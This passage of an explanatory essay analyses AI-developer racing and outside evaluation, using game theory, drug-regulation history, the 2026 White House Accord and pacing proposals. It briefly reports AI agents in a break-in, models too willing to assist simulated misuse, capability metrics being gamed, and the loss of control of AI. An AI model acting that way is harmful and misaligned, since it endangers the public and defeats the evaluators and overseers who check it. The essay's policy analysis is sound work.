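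| Proposal | Who evaluates | What failing leads to | Must a model pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | A government agency or authorised private organisations | The government can block or reverse the release | Yes, above a computing threshold |
| Hassabis | A standards body, working with federal agencies and national laboratories | Nothing fixed at first; later, no release in the US | Not at first |
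| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private organisations, which assess safety frameworks | The government can restrict a model in an emergency | No |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The developer doesn't get approval to release | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | The government can block the release | Yes, mostly after 18 months |

The argument about relative position applies most directly to proposals with a "yes" in the last column. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to be audited, so none of them could save money by refusing an audit. But a developer could still release a model sooner by testing only as much as its auditor expected.

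It also matters that the test covers internal use, because a developer can gain a lead by using an untested model to write its code or run its research long before customers see it. A test that applies only to releases leaves that advantage in place.

### Queues, China and the power of incumbents

David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, has dismissed mandatory approval as a "DMV for AI", referring to the Department of Motor Vehicles, where drivers in many American states wait in line for a licence. He objects that new models would have to wait for approval while Chinese developers gained ground.

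A queue would raise *k* for everyone, but it could do more damage if some developers waited longer than others. Suppose an evaluator needs 30 days for each model and can handle only one at a time. If two developers submit models on the same day, one can release after 30 days and the other only after 60. The second developer loses a month for reasons unrelated to safety. Developers would then still have a reason to race, submitting models early and perhaps before finishing their own tests. An evaluator with enough staff and computing power to test several models at once could avoid this, which is one reason Hassabis wants substantial funding. Several private evaluators working in parallel could also shorten the wait.

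Sacks's point about China is harder to answer with a larger budget, because only the developers that the rule covers share the delay. Hassabis's later phase would apply to Chinese models sold in the United States, but not to their sale or use elsewhere.

Another worry is that large companies would use the gate to keep out smaller ones. Suppose the test costs the larger company, A, 1 and the smaller company, B, 4. A then ends up with 5 and gains from the rule, while B ends up with 2, less than the 3 it would have had without the gate. People are naturally suspicious when companies that could easily afford the tests propose them, and Hassabis would also have the standards body consult leading developers when writing the first tests. But he wants independent experts and representatives of open-source AI on the body's board, and he expects it eventually to write tests without the companies' help.

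Exempting smaller developers reduces the problem. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July FRONTIER Act applied reporting duties to developers that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and reserved its heavier duties for larger companies. In a statement, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office defended linking coverage to large research and development budgets as a way to spare smaller innovators red tape. But an exemption can't cover a small company that builds a model as powerful as the leaders' models without leaving a dangerous model untested.

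The most serious practical objection is that nobody yet knows what a model should have to pass. Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in favour of licensed private verifiers, concedes that researchers can't tell when they have tested a model enough to call it safe. It presents the licences as a way to attract money and talent to the science of testing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, similarly criticised OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, saying that its most important requirements, including evaluations for severe risks and third-party audits, relied on methods that "do not yet exist".

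If the mandatory tests are poorly chosen, they could burden developers and still let dangerous models through. Amodei writes that when Anthropic set itself a fixed list of safety requirements, it was likely to spend 95 percent of its compliance effort on requirements that turned out to matter little, while missing some of the largest risks. A company can revise its own policy within months, but Congress can take years to change a law. That is a reason to let a regulator update the tests, which Hassabis proposes doing every quarter at first. The risk of choosing poor tests also supports his proposal to make passing compulsory only after the tests have been shown to work, although careful developers would remain at a competitive disadvantage until then.

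### Punishing the careless or rewarding the careful

A mandatory test is one way to slow down developers that cut testing short. Policymakers could instead help careful developers go faster, for example with public funding or access to computing power. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares the two approaches in a model of a technology race.

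In their model, two developers race through about 100 rounds of development towards a large prize. In each round, a safe developer pays a small cost and advances one step. An unsafe developer pays nothing and advances faster, by 1.5 steps in many of their simulations, but may lose everything in a disaster. Developers copy the strategies of those that do better. At intermediate levels of risk, unsafe development spreads even though everyone would be better off if all were safe, a dilemma like the one in the running example.

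Repeated play doesn't solve the problem here. Han and colleagues tried a strategy that often sustains cooperation in other games, in which a developer begins safely and then copies its rival's previous move. It made no difference, because an unsafe rival is already ahead after the first round and can keep its lead and take the whole prize.

They then added safe developers that punish or reward their rivals. A punisher slows an unsafe rival in the next round but also slows itself, as a company might by refusing to collaborate. A rewarder speeds up a safe rival but loses some of its own speed, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff.

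In the dilemma, punishment usually reduced unsafe development at least as well as rewards. It could work even when the punisher lost as much speed as it took from its rival. In that case the strongest punishments worked best, including those that stopped both developers completely. Rewards did better only when the giver gave up a lot and the recipient gained considerably more. Safe developers could also free-ride by accepting rewards and giving none. These free-riders did better than rewarders, so rewarders remained rare, although even a few could help safe development spread.

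When the risk was low compared with the speed gained by skipping precautions, unsafe development was better for everyone, but highly effective punishers suppressed it anyway. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, and found that rewards did not cause it. They therefore recommend rewards when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, and strong sanctions when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft and medical products.

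Amodei compares AI with the same two industries and argues that its risks are now clear. Readers who accept that judgement can cite this model in favour of a mandatory test, and those who doubt it can cite the model in favour of rewards. The support is indirect in either case, because in the model competing developers give the punishments and rewards, which slows their own progress. Han and colleagues left incentives from institutions such as regulators to later research.

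### What happened when medicines faced a stricter gate

Drug regulation shows how a mandatory test can burden an industry. From 1938, an American drug maker had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, but could go ahead if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) didn't object within a set time. In 1962 Congress also required companies to prove in controlled studies that a drug worked, and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval.

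The economist Sam Peltzman published a highly critical assessment of the 1962 amendments in 1973. He used data from before 1962 to build a statistical model of how many new drugs companies introduced as the market grew, then estimated how many would have appeared without the law. Introductions had fallen from about 40 a year to about 16, and Peltzman attributed most of the fall to the amendments.

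Peltzman also looked for benefits. If doctors had been prescribing many useless new drugs before 1962, demand for those drugs should have dropped as doctors learned from experience. Peltzman found little sign of such a drop and concluded that the law had harmed patients overall, about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their medicines.

In the running example, if a gate reduced each developer's releases by 60 percent without changing the value of each release, the payoff of 6 would fall to 2.4. Developers would then be worse off than if both had cut testing short.

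Later researchers disputed how much of the decline the law had caused. The number of new American drugs had started to fall before 1962, and it also fell in Britain, which did not yet require proof that drugs worked. In 1978, the economists Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the two countries and found that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. This suggests that American regulation had a substantial effect, but so did other causes, such as a shortage of promising research ideas. A count of new drugs also gives a minor variation on an existing medicine the same weight as a breakthrough.

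Peltzman's conclusion about useless drugs also conflicts with a large official review. After the 1962 law, the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to assess whether drugs that had reached the market since 1938 were effective. By 1984 the FDA had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Many of these products may have sold poorly, so the two findings measure different things, but the review makes it hard to believe that the old market had little waste.

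Premarket drug review in the United States is best known for preventing harm from thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, repeatedly asked the company for more evidence that the drug was safe, which kept it off sale in the United States until the birth defects came to light. The FDA counted 17 affected births in the country, some of them to mothers who had taken samples the company gave doctors for testing. However, Kelsey acted under the 1938 law, so the case supports safety testing before release more than the requirements added in 1962. Nobody can count the injuries avoided because companies abandoned drugs they expected to fail review.

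Under either law, a company could not overtake a competitor by selling a drug without submitting any evidence of its safety. Advocates of an AI gate want the same effect. But drug approval is slow. Amodei writes that a drug candidate now typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process, and in the same essay he calls for both a gate for AI and faster drug regulation. Hassabis's review would take up to 30 days, which should discourage far fewer products than years of clinical trials do. However, drug regulators can judge a medicine by whether patients recover, and AI evaluators have no comparably direct measure of whether a model is safe.

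## The case for agreements among developers, checked by outsiders

A law can take years to pass. In the meantime, rival developers could make a joint commitment to test, or to slow down, on the same terms. An obvious objection is that each developer would break the commitment whenever it would gain by doing so. Supporters reply that AI developers compete again with every generation of models, so a developer that cheats in one generation has to deal with the same rivals in the next. Outside evaluators would make sure those rivals learned of the cheating.

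### How repeated play can sustain testing

Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Each tests thoroughly until it learns that the other has cut testing short, and from then on it always cuts its own testing short. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger.

If A keeps the agreement, it gets 6 in every period. If it cheats and B finds out at the end of the period, A gets 8 once and 3 in every period afterwards. Cheating therefore gains 2 now and loses 3 in each later period. How much those losses matter depends on A's discount factor, *δ*, the value A puts on a payoff in the next period relative to the same payoff now. With a *δ* of 0.9, a payoff of 10 next period is worth 9 now.

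The later losses are worth 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + 3*δ*³ and so on, which adds up to 3*δ*/(1 − *δ*). This is at least as large as the gain of 2 when

*δ* ≥ (8 − 6)/(8 − 3) = 0.4.

A developer that values next period's payoff at 40 percent or more of today's will keep testing, without any law or fine.

If B instead takes four periods to find out, A gets 8 four times before its payoff drops to 3. The condition becomes *δ*⁴ ≥ 0.4, so *δ* must be at least about 0.80.

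| Periods of cheating before the rival finds out | Smallest discount factor that sustains testing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.93 |

In this argument, the evaluator's job is to shorten the delay by finding cheating quickly and telling B. The evaluator doesn't have to punish anyone, because B does that by cutting its own tests.

If an evaluator instead has a fixed chance *q* of catching the cheater in each period, testing survives if *δ* is at least 2/(2 + 3*q*). That threshold is 0.57 when *q* is one-half and 0.87 when *q* is one-tenth.

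Ordinary impatience is unlikely to break such an agreement. A company that values a payoff a year away at 90 percent of one today would keep testing even if cheating took eight years to discover. The greater danger is that the race may end before cheating is discovered. If A thinks there is a 50 percent chance each year that one company will win for good, it values a payoff a year away at only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 of one today, and an evaluator must be able to discover cheating within about 14 months to keep A testing. If the chance is 80 percent, the limit is about six months.

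These figures assume that neither developer knows which round will be the last. If both knew it would be the tenth, both would cut testing in that round, since no punishment could follow. Their choices in the ninth round could then not affect the tenth, so they would cut testing in the ninth as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

The calculation also gives both developers a fresh start in each period, but in the race modelled by Han, Pereira and colleagues, a lead gained in the first round could last to the finish. Whether repeated play helps AI developers therefore depends heavily on whether a lead of a few months fades or grows.

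False accusations are another danger. If an evaluator wrongly reported cheating in one period out of 20, a grim trigger would end the agreement after about 20 periods on average, even if nobody had cheated. Under a milder rule, both developers would cut testing for one period and then resume thorough testing. In the running example, this rule is enough to deter cheating if *δ* is at least two-thirds and the rival finds out within a period. With six developers instead of two, even one period of retaliation would result in six poorly tested products.

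### Promises with sanctions attached

Releasing more unsafe products is an odd way to enforce a safety agreement. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models an alternative. It adds promises to the technology race from the earlier model, and a developer that breaks its promise loses speed.

Before the race, two developers can promise each other to take precautions in every round. The promise takes effect only if both make it. If one breaks it, either the other developer or an institution outside the race can slow it down, though a developer that does this also slows itself. A developer that never promised can skip precautions without being punished. The model has five strategies when the developers do the punishing themselves.

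| Strategy | Promises to be safe? | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Committed punisher | Yes | Safe if the other also promises, otherwise unsafe; punishes a broken promise |
| Committed non-punisher | Yes | The same, but leaves punishment to others |
| False promiser | Yes | Always unsafe |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always unsafe |
| Independent safe developer | No | Always safe |

In the main simulations, unsafe developers moved 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. At that speed, unsafe development is better for the developers as a group if the probability of disaster is below one-third. Between one-third and about 78 percent, they would all be better off developing safely but tend not to. Above 78 percent, they tend to develop safely without intervention.

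The option to promise improved the results in the first two ranges. At low risk, open risk-takers prevailed, so the group kept the benefits of moving fast. Without promises, punishment that slowed the punisher little and its target a lot suppressed unsafe development there too, which is the over-regulation found in the earlier model. In much of the middle range, committed punishers took over. When punishing slowed the punisher as much as the target, promises led to less unsafe development than punishment alone, although some false promisers survived. Sanctions from an outside institution gave similar results.

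Committed punishers succeed because they take safety precautions only with partners that have made the same promise. If a developer refuses to promise, the punishers also skip precautions, so it cannot exploit them. A developer that promises falsely can exploit them only until the punishment starts.

Han and colleagues see a practical advantage in voluntary commitments, because developers decide for themselves whether to commit. A regulator that punishes all unsafe development needs to know how risky the technology is, which is often unclear until it is widely used. But in the model, a disaster harms only the developers, who lose their winnings. If it also killed bystanders, developers might openly refuse to commit when everyone else would want them to.

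Detection is also guaranteed in the model, where the partner or institution always knows who was unsafe in the previous round. An evaluator would have to provide that information. Each agreement in the model is between two developers. Han and colleagues expect larger races to behave similarly but left commitments among many developers to later research.

### Policies that depend on what rivals do

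OpenAI already has a policy that resembles the committed punisher's. Its *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, sets out the safeguards that must be in place before OpenAI releases a dangerous model. OpenAI may adjust those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

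Critics can read the clause as permission to join a race to the bottom, but it may also discourage rivals from starting one. The retaliation is limited, however, which weakens the deterrent. If B's partial relaxation left a cheating A with a payoff of 5 in each later period instead of 3, A would need a discount factor of at least two-thirds to keep testing. If it left A with 6 or more, no discount factor would be high enough to keep A testing.

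Versions of Anthropic's policy from 2024 and 2025 contained a similar exception. In the 2026 revision, Anthropic instead promises to match competitors' safety measures if all of them can show that they have contained catastrophic risk. To apply this promise, or OpenAI's clause, which can loosen the rules after bad news about a rival, a company needs reliable information about other companies' safeguards. Companies rarely have it.

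### Rivals testing each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic made a first attempt to get such information directly. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Both published their results in August as *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025).

Each company credited the other's models with some strengths. Anthropic found OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, about as well behaved as its own models or better. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were too willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more but made more mistakes.

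The exercise showed that competitors can test each other's models and publish unflattering results. But it demanded much less of them than an agreement would. The models were already on sale, so nobody had to delay a release. The tests measured how the models behaved, which is weak evidence of how thoroughly each company had tested them beforehand.

In September 2026 Elon Musk proposed a much broader version, in which companies would test one another's models before release. According to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), he wanted it to include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies".

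Rivals have the expertise to find flaws and a commercial reason to look hard for them. They also have a reason to exaggerate those flaws, since a bad report could delay a competitor's product. Early access might also show them how that product works. Companies that test each other repeatedly could start to go easy on each other. An evaluator with no model of its own has less at stake in the result, which is one argument for having a third party do the testing.

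### Evaluators as the first step towards pacing

The most ambitious plan for an agreement among developers is also about pacing, which means deliberately advancing AI capabilities more slowly than a developer could. In September, Amodei (2026) argued for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* because AI was speeding up its own development and because OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in had shown what a large group of misdirected AI agents could do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

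The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuous access like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

The evaluators come first because the later steps depend on them. Amodei calls them the key to verifying any commitment on pace. They would check whether a company was keeping its promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. In the repeated game, evaluators already inside a company could notice a skipped test during training, before the model went on sale. That would shorten the delay in detection far more than an annual audit would.

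Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. It could do this because hosting evaluators is much less of a burden on a company than slowing down alone. Amodei presented the second step as one that companies would have to take together. He argued that coordinated pacing would give safety research more time without developers losing their commercial advantage, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

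If every company slows by the same amount, the leader stays in the lead. That makes a slowdown attractive to the leader, but gives the companies behind it more reason to refuse or to cheat. Altman and Musk nevertheless responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all.

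Rubio-Licht, citing CNN, reported in mid-September that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body to test advanced models before release. The talks grew out of Hassabis's July proposal. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a technology policy nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour by themselves. Bogen wanted standards for measurement, a way to report failed checks to people outside the company, and a requirement to fix what testers find.

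AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, called on every leading developer to host several evaluation organisations. Under its conditions, developers should not own these organisations, have other significant business with them or make payment depend on their findings. The evaluators should keep control of what they publish and should disclose how much access they had.

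Anthropic has made some progress on its own promise. In September, its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. It acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's evaluators also include SecureBio, which works on biological risks.

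Amodei also thinks a company can get others to adopt safety practices without a formal agreement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. According to Amodei, those companies almost always became more interested in a practice after a few candidates had mentioned it. If that is right, competition for staff rewards careful companies even when customers don't. But the same essay also proposes laws to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and to limit the speed of AI development, so Amodei evidently doesn't expect example and agreement to be enough.

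### The White House Accord

Leading developers have made joint safety commitments before. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would test their models before release, partly with independent experts. In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. A more recent agreement, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, gives outside auditors a larger role. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and Musk's xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. It is also called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

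Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it asks of companies training and releasing the most advanced models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during both training and use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
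2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though its measures could later become law. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

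The accord has some parts that are useful in the repeated game. It brings most of the leading American developers into one agreement, gives each an outside auditor and has them meet regularly, so they can raise suspicions with one another. But it sets no common test or pace, which makes it hard to say what would count as cheating. Each auditor reports to the company's own directors, and unless the other signatories also see the results, an audit doesn't help them discover cheating sooner.

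The accord had no dates for two months. On 3 December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the White House published a schedule. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists it as follows:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical safeguards |
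| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those safeguards, and try to convene the independent board committee |

Stan notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company can therefore meet its auditing deadline by signing a contract. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is also no penalty for missing a date. Still, the schedule makes one kind of failure easy to see, because by January anyone can ask which of the six companies have named an auditor.

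### A shared limit on capability

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed an agreement with a clearer boundary. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), developers would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time.

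An agreement like this needs a measure of capability that every company accepts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. Lower perplexity means better predictions. An evaluator could compute it by running the model on a secret collection of documents. This would take far less time than a full audit and leave little room for dispute.

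Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which gave Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text.

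The objection is serious for any agreement that depends on a single number. In the repeated game, B can see whether A did exactly what it promised. But if A can keep its perplexity above the limit while its models become more dangerous in other ways, an evaluator will truthfully report that A has complied, and B will fall behind without knowing why. A broader set of tests would be harder to evade, but it would also be harder for companies to agree on and take evaluators longer to run. Still, within a week two direct competitors had moved from general support for pacing to discussing how to measure it.

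### Could an agreement break antitrust law?

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to delay the release of better products can look like one. Amodei conceded in September that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging", and asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could talk about safety. Altman replied that safety work did not have to wait for a waiver.

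Within a week of Amodei's essay, a group of chatbot subscribers sued. Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports their claim that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Companies may normally reach the same decision independently, even if each knows what the others are doing, so the subscribers would have to show an agreement. That becomes easier to show the better the companies verify each other's promises.

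Good intentions would not necessarily protect AI companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose members had agreed not to compete on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work, but the Court held that competitors cannot defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI companies would be making a very similar argument if they justified a joint slowdown by saying that competition makes them cut testing short.

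Encouragement from the White House may not protect developers either. In a 1940 case about oil prices, the Supreme Court held that informal approval from officials did not make an agreement among competitors lawful. A statute would be a safer basis for an agreement, which is one reason supporters of pacing ask for government help.

Courts have good reason to distrust competitors that say they are cooperating for the public's benefit. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies settled the case without admitting wrongdoing. AI developers could likewise agree on a weak safety test and use it to resist demands for a better one.

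Lawyers disagree about how much needs to change. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, found that some forms of cooperation proposed by AI safety researchers could conflict with European competition law, and suggested ways to reduce the conflict. In 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most who answered opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators (US Chamber of Commerce, *AI & Antitrust*, 2026).

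The risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Competitors in many industries write technical standards together, and American courts usually weigh the benefits of such standards against the harm to competition. An agreement to use the same safety test, with each company free to release once it passes, is therefore easier to defend than an agreement on how fast to advance. An outside evaluator can also reduce the risk by reviewing each company's plans and test results and telling the others only whether that company has kept its promise, so rivals never see each other's release dates or prices.

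Punishing a developer that breaks the agreement is harder to arrange lawfully. Another signatory could respond by relaxing its own safeguards under a policy it wrote alone, which requires no agreement with anyone but makes its product less safe. The signatories could instead agree to stop sharing research or computing power with the cheater, as developers in the model of voluntary commitments slow down a partner that breaks its word. That would avoid the added risk to the public, but courts have treated some joint refusals to deal with a competitor as illegal regardless of the reason.

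## The case that evaluation leaves the race as it was

Supporters of public information, mandatory tests and joint commitments all expect outside evaluation to ease the competition between AI developers. Sceptics expect the race to go on much as before, because developers are driven mainly by the reward for reaching powerful AI first, which evaluation doesn't change. Some also think evaluators make the race easier to defend, or that developers haven't yet made safety claims precise enough to check.

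### A prize that audits do not touch

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models three developers racing through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses only what share of its computing power it uses to make its models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers.

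The developers compete for a commercial prize, and a head start improves the odds of winning it. In the main version, a developer that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning instead of one-third. But a catastrophe at any one developer, such as losing control of its AI, wipes out the value of all three. Slower research reduces this danger by giving safety researchers more time to learn before the models become more capable.

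Gan measures the danger as a cumulative hazard, *H*, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*). A hazard of 1.39, for example, means a probability of 75 percent. A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers *H* by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Here *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a head start improves a developer's odds, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With Gan's values of *N* = 3, *r* = 0.0025, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the first term is 0.0075 and the second is 0.075, for a total of 0.0825. The first term exceeds *r* because each developer counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates. The second term reflects a developer's chance of taking the prize from a rival.

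Suppose a common rule sets the same research share for all three developers, at the level that maximises their combined payoff. Slowing down together doesn't change anyone's odds of winning, and the combined payoff reflects the danger to every developer. Another month of delay then needs to lower *H* by only 0.0025 to be worthwhile, one thirty-third as much.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
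|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Developers choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with no time limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord and its outside audits. Because the Accord sets no limit on speed, it leaves every term in the racing developer's threshold unchanged, so it doesn't slow the race in the model. If audits made safety research more productive, developers would speed up, because each month of delay would remove less danger. If safety research were 25 percent more productive and nobody changed pace, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But racing developers would raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, so the probability would fall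 only to 66 percent.

A single careful developer doesn't achieve much either. If one slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and that drop is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

These numbers are a scenario's assumptions and the results calculated from them, not estimates of what will happen. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set *κ* so that racing developers would spend half their computing power on research. Gan therefore assumes a fast race and calculates how strongly the prize must reward speed to explain it.

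The share of the danger that comes from the reward for speed also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the reward first closes 91 percent of the gap between the race and the common rule. Removing it after each developer already counts all of the danger from its own research would close only 39 percent. If Gan starts from a 25 percent probability of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, the two figures drop to 69 and 20 percent.

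### Testing more at the same speed

The speed of capability research and the thoroughness of testing can change independently. Suppose a developer finishes training a new model every four months, and an audit adds two weeks to the testing of each one. If the developer trains the next model while evaluators examine the last, its tenth model comes out two weeks late. The delay would be 20 weeks if each model had to pass before training could start on the next.

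The first kind of audit sets a developer back only slightly in the race. That helps if the aim is to let developers test thoroughly without falling behind, but not if rapid progress is itself the danger. METR also argued in January 2025 that pre-release testing is not an adequate way to manage AI risk, because models can be dangerous before they are released.

Gan's result is therefore compatible with the earlier arguments for evaluation. In the running example, developers choose only whether to test thoroughly, and an evaluator might help both to do so without reducing their spending on capability research. Gan's model leaves out that choice by fixing the effort that goes into safety. It also leaves out revenue from customers, so a developer would lose no revenue by moving computing power from customers to safety, and Gan notes that a developer free to choose would do so. Because developers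 in the model have no temptation to neglect safety, the model can't show whether evaluators would reduce it.

The model does give a rough idea of how much greater thoroughness might reduce the risk of catastrophe. In one calculation, Gan requires every developer to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety. The developers put the remaining 75 percent into capability research, which by Gan's formula shortens the takeoff period from 18 months to about 16. Even so, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75.0 to 53.6 percent.

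The probability would be 4.1 percent if developers kept the same safety share and followed a common rule on speed with no time limit. Such a rule is very demanding. In the main version, developers would spend less than a thousandth of their computing power on capability research for nearly six years. Audits look weak beside that rule, but a rule that added no more than a year would leave the probability at 47 percent. In this scenario, five times as much safety work therefore provides about three-quarters of the benefit of a year's delay.

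However, an auditor can confirm that developers spend 25 percent on safety only if someone has required them to, and the Accord requires no such share. The work they fund must also reduce the danger, which is harder to check than an amount of computing power.

Evaluation can also slow research when someone sets a limit on the measured risk. The AI Futures Project's example includes a regime where outside assessors estimate the risk from each company and the government caps it. The group judged that this would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent, and Gan used that judgement to set how quickly safety research reduces danger. The pessimistic result about the Accord and the optimistic result about capped risk come from the same scenario, and outsiders examine the companies in both.

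### Who has to prove what

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence think evaluators do harm by putting the burden of proof on the wrong side. Leading researchers have warned that AI could cause human extinction, but they disagree about how likely this is and how to prevent it. The campaigners argue that a company should therefore have to stop unless it can prove its work safe. Evaluators usually let the work continue while they look for evidence that a particular model is dangerous. If they find none, the company proceeds, even though the tests may have missed the danger.

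Suppose evaluators examine ten models, eight safe and two dangerous. They prove that four of the safe models are safe and that one of the dangerous models is dangerous. The other five results are inconclusive.

| Rule | Models released | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|---|
| A company may release unless someone proves danger | 9 | 1 |
| A company may release only if it proves safety | 4 | 0 |

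The evaluators do the same work under both rules, so the outcome depends on how the law treats an inconclusive result. A gate for AI could put the burden of proof on developers, as American drug law did with drug makers in 1962. But the second rule also keeps four safe models off the market, and if evaluators could never prove a model safe, it would amount to a ban.

The campaigners reply that such laws barely exist, and that evaluation has drawn money and talented people away from the effort to pass them. Supporters answer that lawmakers can't easily require a test that nobody knows how to run, so evaluators have to develop the methods first. The European Union's code of practice for the most capable models already calls for external evaluation in many cases, and the American bills would also rely on outside evaluators. This weakens the claim that evaluation replaces regulation, but it doesn't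 show that the same people and money would have achieved less through campaigning.

METR gives another reason to look for evidence before the law demands it. In describing its mission, it warns that once the danger is obvious, events could move too quickly for people to respond, so the world needs early warnings. It also says openly that humanity could lose control of AI. Critics had complained that evaluators seldom mentioned extinction and that the public could mistake their silence for reassurance.

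### Borrowed credibility

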